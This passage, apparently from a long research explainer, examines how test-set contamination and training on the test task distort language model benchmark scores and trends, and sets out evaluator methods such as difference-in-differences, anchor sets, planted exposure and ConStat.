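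Results for newer models were less clear. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 showed no jump at their cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3-0324's estimate was significant only at dates before its own cutoff. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, which leakage cannot explain under the method's assumptions. Zhang and Stadie attribute it to the control models, which improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems. An error of about 12 points is larger than either of the two positive results, so the method depends heavily on the checks at other dates.

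They also could not convert the jumps into corrected overall scores. Extending GPT-4o's later trend backwards gave corrections from −10.5 to 17.2 points, depending on the shape of the trend and the period used. GPT-4's June 2023 version was uncontaminated on every problem, but it was a weak control because its scores followed a different pattern over time.

### One signal in forecasting

Zhang and Stadie also looked for leakage in leading models' forecasts. Their strongest result is for GPT-5.5, whose cutoff was December 2025. They compared its backtest with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts could not contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

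This is probably a real effect, but it comes from only 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. The same method gave a significant jump of 0.030 in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 had no cutoff, and similar checks on another model gave jumps of up to 0.048. When Zhang and Stadie used models from other companies as controls, GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 and no longer significant. Those controls had cutoffs in January 2026, so their training data might have included some of the same outcomes, which would make the jump look smaller.

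The other tests found no significant leakage. The table shows each estimate with its detection limit, the smallest effect the test would have had an 80% chance of finding.

| Test | Model | Estimate | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Comparison with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.020 | 0.098 |
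| | Kimi K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | −0.000 | 0.046 |

These limits are high. In the twin experiment, sixteen documents stating the outcome of each question added only about 0.04. Five of the nine tests would more likely than not have missed an effect of that size, and the other four had only about a 56% to 68% chance of finding it. The comparison with GPT-5 could also miss leakage in Qwen3.5. Its dividing date was July 2025, and Qwen3.5's training data may include outcomes from both sides of that date. Equal leakage on both sides would cancel out. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5's forecasts deteriorated faster than theirs. This faster deterioration may have hidden some leakage.

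### What applies to other benchmarks

The proof that scores alone cannot identify inflation applies to any score with a fixed minimum and maximum, including accuracy on mathematics or coding tests. The two remedies also apply to any such score if their assumptions are met, but the *w*(2 − *w*) law does not apply to ordinary accuracy. Most benchmarks also lack anything like the crowd forecasts, made before the outcomes, that Zhang and Stadie used to measure each question's difficulty.

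The size of the recency effect must be measured separately for each kind of question, because forecasting depends on current events, while the methods needed for a new contest problem may be decades old. On questions synthesised from research papers, most models did slightly better after their cutoffs, so the drops of about 0.05 in forecasting can't be used to predict how an uncontaminated model would score on those questions.

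Question types also differ in how reliably a date shows when the answer became available. Few people know the outcome of an event before it happens, but a new programming problem may closely match one in older training data. Leakage would then continue after the cutoff, and the remedies would measure only the extra benefit from leakage on older problems. Because research papers often circulate before publication, *BioStudyBench* dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints.

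A question can leak its answer even when the outcome is correctly dated. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models to predict whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The registry records its figure for the number of patients after the outcome, even though the figure looks like part of the trial's design. This field accounted for about three-quarters of a simple statistical model's skill above chance. The language models could also name most trials from their designs alone. Comparisons between models with different cutoffs gave some evidence against memorisation, but there were few recent trials and they differed in kind from the older ones.

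A control model can help when the question-generation method changes too, but only if the change affects both models equally. If synthesised questions lower a clean control's score by 3 points and would lower the target's by 10 even without contamination, difference-in-differences would show 7 points of inflation that don't exist.

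## Do rising scores across model generations show rising capability?

Contamination can inflate every score on a benchmark without changing the trend across model generations. If it adds 10 points to both an older model's score and a newer one's, the difference between them is still correct. Contamination distorts the trend only when it adds more to one generation's scores than to another's.

Contamination can inflate two models' scores by different amounts even if they recall memorised solutions equally often, because recall only helps on problems a model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose an older model can solve 40% of the problems without recall and a newer one 80%, and *w*, the chance of reproducing a memorised solution, is 30% for both. By Zhang and Stadie's formula for pass-or-fail tests, contamination adds 18 points to the older model's score and 6 to the newer one's. They score 58%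 and 86%, a measured improvement of 28 points when the real one is 40. Contamination would exaggerate progress in this example only if the newer model's *w* exceeded 90%.

False progress is easier to produce when capability stays constant, because any increase in *w* then raises the score. Scores can also rise without leaked questions when developers give newer models more practice on the kind of task in the test.

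### Training on the test task

A developer might add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Models trained with more computing power usually score higher, so they compared models at equal training compute. They estimated this as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, and fitted a regression:

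*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* its training compute, *r* the accuracy expected from guessing and ε the error. A model scores no better than guessing until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*ₑ, after which its accuracy rises by α for each unit of log *C*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so the coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at the same compute.

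That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. If accuracy rose by 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, an older model would need about three times as much compute to catch up on MMLU.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 because developers began reporting practices such as including instructions and answers in pretraining data around then. Moving the date by a few months didn't change the findings.

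They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The team fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and this lead also disappeared once both groups received the same training.

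These results compare models at equal compute, so newer models may still have been better overall. Developers also used more compute, and scores still rose with compute after the fine-tuning. The regression also leaves out some efficiency gains. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, but it is much smaller and so takes less compute to run.

The GSM8K result is also harder to interpret than the MMLU one. Picking a letter from a list is mostly a test-taking skill, but a model can learn mathematics from 600,000 problems. If newer models had learned more mathematics, teaching it to the older ones would remove a lead that reflected real capability.

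### The same questions in another format

The team's clearest evidence comes from changing how models answer. On MMLU, evaluators give the model four lettered options and it picks one. On ARC-Challenge and the commonsense test HellaSwag, they usually don't list the options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

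With this usual scoring, the newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag at equal compute. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the answer options as in MMLU, the newer models gained a large lead, similar to the one they had on MMLU. Fine-tuning all the models on multiple-choice questions removed this lead. The newer models' lead on MMLU also disappeared when the team scored MMLU by the probability of each answer.

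The models and questions were the same, so format alone turned a flat trend into a rising one. An evaluator who had switched formats between generations could easily have mistaken the effect of the format for progress.

The team concludes that newer models did better on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple choice, not because they had memorised the test. The format change alone doesn't establish this, because a model that has memorised a question may fail to use it in a different form, as some of the Hubble models did. The fine-tuning result is better evidence, since newer models that had memorised MMLU's answers should have kept an advantage after the older ones were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions.

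But fine-tuning can also weaken a model's memorization of leaked answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a mathematics benchmark's training set made models better at predicting the test set if they had already seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but worse if they had seen more. Giving all models the same fine-tuning may therefore remove some of the benefit that heavily contaminated models get from leaked answers, as well as differences in how much the models have practiced.

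### Equal preparation on newer models

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026, first posted in July 2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training set, then checked how closely the model rankings agreed across benchmarks.

Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement used here, is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there were no ties, this would mean that two benchmarks agreed on average on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

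Whether a new model outranks an old one can therefore depend on the benchmark, and unequal preparation seems to be an important reason. The improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks, because *Train-before-Test* excluded six that showed anomalies during fine-tuning, such as too many models failing to improve.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared models trained for mathematical reasoning differently. They used reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded a model when its answer matched the one it gave most often to that question. This method avoids having to choose a training set, which changed one model's accuracy on a mathematics test by more than 16 points.

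Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training had outscored the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model went through the new procedure, the gap almost disappeared, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage.

The 27-point figure comes from scores that other teams published, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves and limited answers to about 3,000 tokens. That limit could lower the scores of models trained to reason at length. The study also compares versions of the same base model, not successive generations. For trends, it mainly shows that a base model can score low despite having ability that a little training brings out.

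Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at thousands of models after fine-tuning. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models did not exceed, then checked whether the same held for later models. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of later models below that score stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, the score attainable at a given level of compute kept rising.

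For these open models, most progress on the four stable benchmarks would therefore have to come from more compute. The rise in mathematics scores shows that better training also mattered there, but that training could have either improved general skills or prepared the models for the test. *Prescriptive Scaling* found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest.

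### Contamination that grows between generations

Direct evidence shows that a newer model can know more about a test than its predecessor. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K3 and the later K3.1 Pro, on tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check work that AI agents do on a computer. The paper looked for cases where a model mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests.

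K3.1 Pro mentioned such requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on 1. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions and wrote the start of their reasoning for them, K3.1 Pro mentioned such requirements on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6. Another language model did the counting. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A model might guess some of these requirements, but guessing doesn't easily explain the increase from one version to the next. The researchers did not measure how much this knowledge raised K3.1 Pro's score.

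They did attempt to correct the scores of four base models that could write out test questions with their answers, by counting every such question as wrong. The average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first place among the four to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

This correction probably removes too much, because a model can often solve a question it has memorised. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions, and the correction lowers its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The published figures imply that it correctly answered about 92% of the questions it reproduced and 86% of the rest. If the rest had not leaked and were equally hard, contamination would have added only about 5 points, not the 74 that the correction removes. Some of the rest had probably leaked too, even though the model didn't reproduce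 them, so 5 points may be too low.

In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether exposure to public tasks had distorted measured progress between model generations. Their benchmark has 84 core tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for making video games. They had released 46 of them in October 2025 without solutions and the other 38 in April 2026 with solutions. In four model families, they checked whether newer models had improved more over older ones on the October tasks, which had been public longer.

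| Model family | Extra improvement on the October tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT | +2.9 points |
| Claude | +0.7 points |
| GLM | −1.6 points |
| Gemini | −5.8 points |
| Average | −1.0 points (95% interval −6.9 to +5.0) |

As in difference-in-differences, a constant difference in difficulty between the two sets cancels out, but the comparison also assumes that real improvements in capability raise both scores by the same amount. That assumption is uncertain, because newer models improved on different kinds of work, such as writing scripts or changing a scene, and the two sets may contain different mixes of that work.

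The average shows no clear effect, but the interval is wide. Newer Claude, GPT and GLM models gained only about 6 points each on the whole benchmark, so an extra gain of 5 points on the older tasks would be large. The effects of two kinds of exposure could also cancel out, since the October tasks had been public longer but only the April tasks had public solutions. The solutions probably had little effect, because they had been public for at most three and a half months when testing ended in July 2026. Turkel and colleagues note that the test can't detect contamination shared by both generations.

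### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model reads a report of a problem and changes the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Many developers used the benchmark to show progress in programming, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI gave two reasons, contamination and faulty tasks, which affect the trend in scores differently.

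To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini produced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1. This may be derivative contamination, because the model could have learned about the parameter from the software's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

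The evidence of faulty tasks comes from a separate OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other 7 had various faults.

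OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If an uncontaminated model could pass none of them, it could score at most 83.6%.

Contamination can hide the limit that incomplete task descriptions put on scores, because a model can still pass if its training data revealed what the tests require. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. But this doesn't show contamination caused the rise, because OpenAI didn't report how many of those tasks earlier models had solved.

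OpenAI's findings are a good reason to stop using the benchmark, but they don't establish its stronger claim that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". OpenAI showed that three models had seen some of the tasks. It did not compare contamination across generations or estimate what any model would have scored without it.

### Unpublished physics problems

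Questions with unpublished answers give better evidence of real progress. GPT-2 solved almost none of the problems in GSM1k, and GPT-4o solved more than 90%, both while the benchmark was still private. Leaked answers can't explain that rise, although training on similar problems could explain part of it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used much harder questions, a set of 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The answers are numbers or sequences that a model can't easily guess. The team tested five AI agents, each a model with tools for writing and running code, once with web access and once without.

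| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Each agent ran only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which no agent solved. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution involved some play on the terms in the question.

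The models had clearly learned a lot from published physics. Many contributors made their problems by changing the conditions of a calculation in one of their recent papers. A model could have trained on the method, but the answer was new, and copying the method could lead to a mistake. For example, one problem adapted a black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes and got it wrong.

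Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaked answers, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems. But one finding makes leakage an unlikely explanation for Astra's score. The team marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers matched. A model that had memorised the original solutions would have repeated the errors.

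### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak into training data. Chandra and colleagues list several important problems that were unsolved until AI agents solved them in 2026, and say that agents became able to do such scientific work with little human supervision in the past few months.

One is a conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in a random network. In an infinite grid where each link is open with the same probability, the open links form an infinite cluster when that probability is above a critical value. The conjecture was that no infinite cluster exists exactly at the critical value. The AI proof covers grids of every dimension from two upwards, and it has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

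AI also disproved the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, with a formal proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds.

Unpublished human work could still contribute to such a result if it reached the model or its developer. That would affect how much of the result to credit to AI, but not whether the proof is correct.

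Models use published mathematics in these proofs, as human mathematicians do, but memorising that mathematics isn't enough to settle a problem the literature left open. These results are therefore strong evidence of capability beyond recall.

### A real rise with an unknown slope

The physics and mathematics results make it very hard to argue that contamination explains all the recent progress. They don't show how fast capability rose, or how much of the score increase on any particular benchmark came from improved capability.

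*TheoPhysEval* tested five agents at a single point in time. Without results for earlier generations on the same problems, it can't show whether the ability to solve them grew steadily or suddenly. It also can't measure much further progress, because Astra has only one problem left to solve. The mathematical results are even less suited to measuring a rate of progress. Developers choose which successes to publish, outsiders rarely know how many attempts failed, and one important proof can't be converted into percentage points.

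Suppose a programming benchmark's best score rises from 50% to 80% over two years. The real improvement could be 15 points if newer models had seen more of the questions in training, or 40 points if the newer questions were harder. Either improvement is consistent with AI solving open problems in 2026. Semantic duplicates of the questions in the training data and changes in which model writes the questions make the real improvement even harder to estimate.

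The measured improvement from one model to the next can also depend on how many tokens the evaluator allows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that later models scored higher at the largest token limit and often needed fewer tokens to start solving tasks. On some benchmarks, but not all, they also made better use of extra tokens.

The experiment with ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag shows most clearly why real progress in AI can't validate the rise in a benchmark's scores. The same models showed almost no improvement at equal compute in one format and a large improvement in the other. Their capabilities were identical in both cases, so an evaluator can't use evidence that AI has become more capable to decide which trend is accurate.

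## How evaluators can separate capability change from contamination

No single comparison shows whether a score rose because of capability or contamination, but an evaluator can rule out the other explanations one at a time by following the steps below in order.

| Step | What it rules out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make every kind of question from both old and new sources | A change of question-generation method at the cutoff | New sources may be harder or easier |
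| 2. Keep the same question writer and prompt, and add a second writer | A change of writer, or one writer's quirks | Flaws that both writers share |
| 3. Keep a private set of questions unchanged for years | New questions as the cause of a trend | Leaks during testing, and practice on similar tasks |
| 4. Measure how often people solve the questions | Large changes in difficulty for people | Changes that affect only models |
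| 5. Test clean control models | Changes in difficulty that affect all models alike | Recency, if the control's knowledge ages differently |
| 6. Plant known exposure in an open model | Questions that can't reveal exposure | The amount of exposure in other models |

### Every method, on both sides of the cutoff

The invented example at the start had four cells, for old and new questions of two kinds. To fill them, the evaluator collects sources from before and after the cutoff and makes both kinds of question from every source. Some questions about old papers will be new, so the evaluator records two dates for each question, when its source first appeared and when someone wrote the question. The evaluator also leaves out sources from the months around the cutoff to avoid putting questions in the wrong cell.

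Both kinds of question should test the same skill, unlike the cloze and synthesised questions that Zhang and colleagues compared in *Test of Time*. For contest problems, evaluators can compare the originals with rewrites that have the same solution. For research papers, mathematicians could write questions by hand from some of the same theorems that the language model uses.

The most useful result is often the interaction, which is the difference between the two post-cutoff drops. Suppose a model's score drops by 9 points on original contest problems and by 5 points on rewritten ones. If the newer problems' added difficulty and any recency effect are the same for both versions, they cancel, and the remaining 4 points are the part of the benefit from exposure that rewriting removes.

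To get the full inflation on the original problems, *B*, the evaluator also needs *s*, the share of the benefit that survives rewriting:

*B* − *sB* = 4, so *B* = 4 / (1 − *s*)

The inflation is 4 points if none of the benefit survives and 8 points if half of it does. The last step, planting known exposure, is a way to estimate *s*.

### The same writers every year

An evaluator who adds questions each year should keep the question-writing model, the prompt and the filters the same. This is difficult with commercial models because developers withdraw them, so a model with downloadable weights is safer. Even then, the same settings may not produce the same questions. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Companies that host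 the same model may also run it in ways that change its abilities.

A frozen writer still has its own training cutoff. Adding a second writer from another developer, with a different cutoff, helps show whether the first writer's cutoff affects scores. If both write questions from the same papers, and scores jump after June 2024 only on the first writer's questions, the first writer is the likely cause, since the papers and the tested models are the same.

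No model should be scored on questions it wrote. If a leading model writes questions but can't be left out of the results, the evaluator can use two writers, have each answer only the other's questions, and compare each with other models on those questions alone. When a writer is replaced, the old and new writers should both write questions from the same sources for one round. The difference in scores between the two sets of questions then measures the effect of changing writers.

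### Private questions that stay the same

An anchor set is a fixed group of private questions that every generation of models answers. Suppose last year's model scored 60% on last year's public questions, and this year's model scores 62% on this year's. If the two models score 55% and 68% on the anchor set, the public scores probably reflect only a small part of the improvement because this year's public questions are harder than last year's.

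*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends keeping part of a benchmark private and using it as a control for contamination. This works best if the evaluator chooses the private part at random. Suppose an evaluator publishes a random 1,000 of 2,000 questions, and a model trained later scores 78% on the public half and 71% on the private half. The halves should be about equally hard, so the gap of 7 points, with a standard error of about 2, is good evidence that the public score is inflated.

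The gap can still understate the inflation if training on the public questions also helps with the private ones, as happened with the murder mysteries. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate more training data and concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce the risk substantially. How much to withhold is still under debate.

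Testing can also leak private questions, because an evaluator who uses a developer's service has to send the developer the questions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has launched a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment. Other evaluators can save a random part of the anchor set for a later year. If newer models then do better on the questions used in earlier tests than on the saved ones, some of the used questions have probably leaked.

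Grading has to stay the same too. If a new language model takes over as the grader, it should regrade the older models' saved answers.

An anchor set also needs some very hard questions, or the best models will soon solve all of it. Hard questions are difficult to tell from broken ones. OpenGameEval has 84 core tasks, including six that none of the 13 models solved in any of 16 attempts. For each of the six, Turkel and colleagues had a human-written solution that passed the checks, so these tasks can be solved and leave room for later models to improve.

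Evaluators can't use fixed questions to separate a model's general ability from the effect of training on the same kind of task. If they have access to the weights, they can reduce differences in that training by fine-tuning all the models equally before the test.

### Difficulty for people and for models

To check whether newer questions are harder, the evaluator can have people answer a random mix of old and new ones without AI. If people solve about half the questions, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,568 independent answers to each set, as calculated later in this section. At five minutes per answer, the two sets would take about 260 hours, compared with about 7 for the GSM1k check.

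The evaluator should compare the two sets' average solve rates rather than select individual questions with matching rates. Each question's rate is noisy, and matching on noisy rates misled the team that rebuilt ImageNet.

Human solve rates have limits, because some questions are harder for models than for people, and few people can answer research-level questions. Clean control models help with both problems, as long as their scores would change over time the same way the target's would without leakage. Zhang and Stadie check this by measuring how the target's lead over the control changes each month on questions that are clean for both. If the lead shrank by 0.2 points a month and the new questions were on average 15 months later than the old ones, about 3 points of the estimated inflation would come from this trend instead of leakage.

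When several models have different cutoffs, one regression can combine all the comparisons:

log-odds that model *m* solves question *i* = *aₘ* − *dᵢ* + β*Eₘᵢ* + γ*EₘᵢVᵢ*

Here *aₘ* is the model's ability and *dᵢ* is the question's difficulty. *Eₘᵢ* is 1 if the question's source appeared before the model's cutoff, and *Vᵢ* is 1 if the question is verbatim. The coefficient β is the effect of possible exposure on rewritten questions, and γ is the extra effect on verbatim ones. Because the same question comes before some models' cutoffs and after others', the regression can separate its difficulty from exposure, but it can't separate the effect of recency from β.

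NIST used a related type of regression in its report AI 800-3 to estimate question difficulty and uncertainty for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The method could naturally be extended to measure contamination.

### Planting known exposure

With an open model, the evaluator can create the exposure, for example with the two-copy design from *LeakScale*. The evaluator can then test both copies on the original questions and the rewrites. If exposure adds 20 points on the originals and 12 on the rewrites, *s* is 0.6, and the 4-point interaction in the earlier example implies 10 points of inflation.

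This experiment also tests whether the benchmark can reveal contamination. If evaluators train an open model on many copies of the questions and their analysis still finds no effect, then finding no effect in a commercial model is very weak evidence that it wasn't contaminated.

The experiment can't measure how much exposure a commercial model had, and the benefit depends heavily on the amount of exposure, as it did in *Hubble*. The value of *s* may also differ between models, or between light and heavy exposure. In the example, inflation would be about 7 points if *s* were 0.4, and 20 points if it were 0.8.

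### ConStat

Evaluators checking an existing benchmark often lack the time or access for all these steps. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a check that needs only test scores. It defines contamination by its effect on scores, so a model counts as contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its results on a similar test would predict. This definition also covers models whose developers never train on the questions but release whichever version scores best on them.

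The second test, called the reference benchmark, may be easier or harder than the original. ConStat corrects for this with a group of reference models that take both tests. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from developers such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random. The difficulty-correction function converts a score *x* on the reference benchmark into the expected score on the original:

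*H*(*x*) = *F*⁻¹(*F*ᵣ(*x*))

*F*ᵣ(*x*) is the share of reference models that score *x* or less on the reference benchmark, and *F*⁻¹ gives the score at the same rank on the original. If a score would place a model above 70% of the reference models on the reference benchmark, *H* returns the score that would place it above 70% of them on the original. In practice, the team sorts the reference models' scores on each test, pairs them by rank and fits a smooth curve through the pairs.

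The estimated excess is the model's actual score on the original benchmark minus its expected score. In the team's worked example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, so the excess is 72 − 37 = 35 points. Subtracting 60% from 72% would give only 12 points because it doesn't account for the original benchmark being much harder for the reference models.

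ConStat measures the uncertainty by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the models and questions. In the worked case, the p-value was 0.01%, so an uncontaminated model would very rarely show an excess this large by chance.

The reference benchmark determines which of three kinds of contamination the test can find:

- *Syntax-specific contamination* is an advantage that fails to carry over to reworded versions of the same questions.
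- *Sample-specific contamination* is an advantage that fails to carry over to new questions of the same kind. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 1,000 of these for each benchmark, as well as the reworded versions.
- *Benchmark-specific contamination* is an advantage that fails to carry over to a different benchmark for the same task, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K.

The third kind is the easiest to misread. Phi-2 had an excess of 36 points on GSM8K compared with MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this was because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options. ConStat assumes that two clean models with the same score on one test would also score the same on the other, and a difference in format can easily break that assumption.

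### How well ConStat worked

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models they had deliberately contaminated. They fine-tuned 70 versions of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of a benchmark, using either the original questions or reworded ones, and discarded nine after problems in training. ConStat detected syntax-specific contamination in 89.1% of the models trained on the original questions (41 of 46) and sample-specific contamination in 98.4% of the remaining models (60 of 61). The best competing methods detected 84.8% and 70.5%, respectively, even though the team had tuned those methods' thresholds on questions known to be clean.

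These rates don't measure how often ConStat would wrongly flag a clean model. They also come from two small models with heavy, deliberate exposure. The one model that the sample-specific test missed had a true effect of about 5 points, as large as many gaps evaluators care about.

ConStat also estimated the size of the effect well (*r*² = 0.94). The team defined the true effect as the gap in performance between the half of the benchmark used in training and the other half. This gap would exclude any benefit that carried over to the other half.

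The GSM8K results give an estimate of *s*, the share of the benefit that survives rewriting. For the models flagged by the syntax-specific test, the average excess was 2.28 times as large when the team compared the originals with new questions instead of reworded ones. The comparison with reworded questions therefore detected about 44% of the excess, and 56% survived the rewording. The surviving share would probably be higher if the average included the models that the reworded test missed. An evaluator who compares only against rewrites could easily miss more than half of the inflation.

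On real models, ConStat's results differ from those of GSM1k. ConStat estimated an excess of 8.3 points for Mistral 7B v0.1 on GSM8K, but the model scored only 2.7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower on GSM1k, but ConStat found no significant sample-specific excess for it. Noise and different prompts may explain some of this, but GSM1k also compares a model's two scores directly, while ConStat compares them with what is normal for the reference models.

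### Where ConStat fails

ConStat measures a target model's score inflation relative to reference models, so it underestimates that inflation if the reference models are contaminated too. For example, if exposure added 10 points to every reference model's score on the original benchmark and 12 points to the target's, ConStat would find an excess of about 2 points. To reduce this problem, the team tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B v0.1. They kept Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B, which they thought were very likely contaminated on several benchmarks, to avoid risking more false alarms.

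Dekoninck and colleagues reply that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. This is reasonable for ranking models, but measuring a trend over several years requires the absolute change. If contamination grows each year and the evaluator keeps switching to newer reference models, the correction will not remove that growth because the reference models share it. Keeping the old reference models avoids this, but only until new models outscore all of them, because the curve has no data beyond the best reference model.

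A generated reference benchmark can also favour some models. The team warns that the questions will probably be easier for the model that wrote them, so ConStat's sample-specific results for that model are unreliable. Its high reference score raises its expected score on the original benchmark, which hides inflation. Models related to it may have a similar but smaller advantage.

The team argues that wrong answer keys affect all models equally, so the correction accounts for them. The *Silencer* results contradict this, because wrong keys favoured the model that wrote them.

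### How many questions are enough

At 50% accuracy, the result on a single question has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average over *n* independent questions has a variance of 0.25/*n*. Difference-in-differences combines four averages, which gives a variance of 1/*n* and a standard error of 1/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 5 points:

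0.05 = 2.8 / √*n*, so *n* = (2.8 / 0.05)² = 3,136

The evaluator needs 3,136 questions in each of the four cells, or 12,544 in all. A simple gap between two cells has half the variance, so the evaluator needs 1,568 questions per cell to measure it.

Few benchmarks are this large. *Test of Time* had 787 physics questions. If half of them came from before a model's cutoff and half from after, and the model solved about 30% of them, the smallest drop an evaluator could detect 80% of the time would be about 9 points.

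If only half of the old questions were in the training data, a 5-point effect shrinks to 2.5 points, and detecting it takes four times as many questions. Questions from the same source also provide less information than independent ones. With five questions per paper and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, detecting the full 5-point effect would take 1.8 times as many questions, or about 5,600 per cell.

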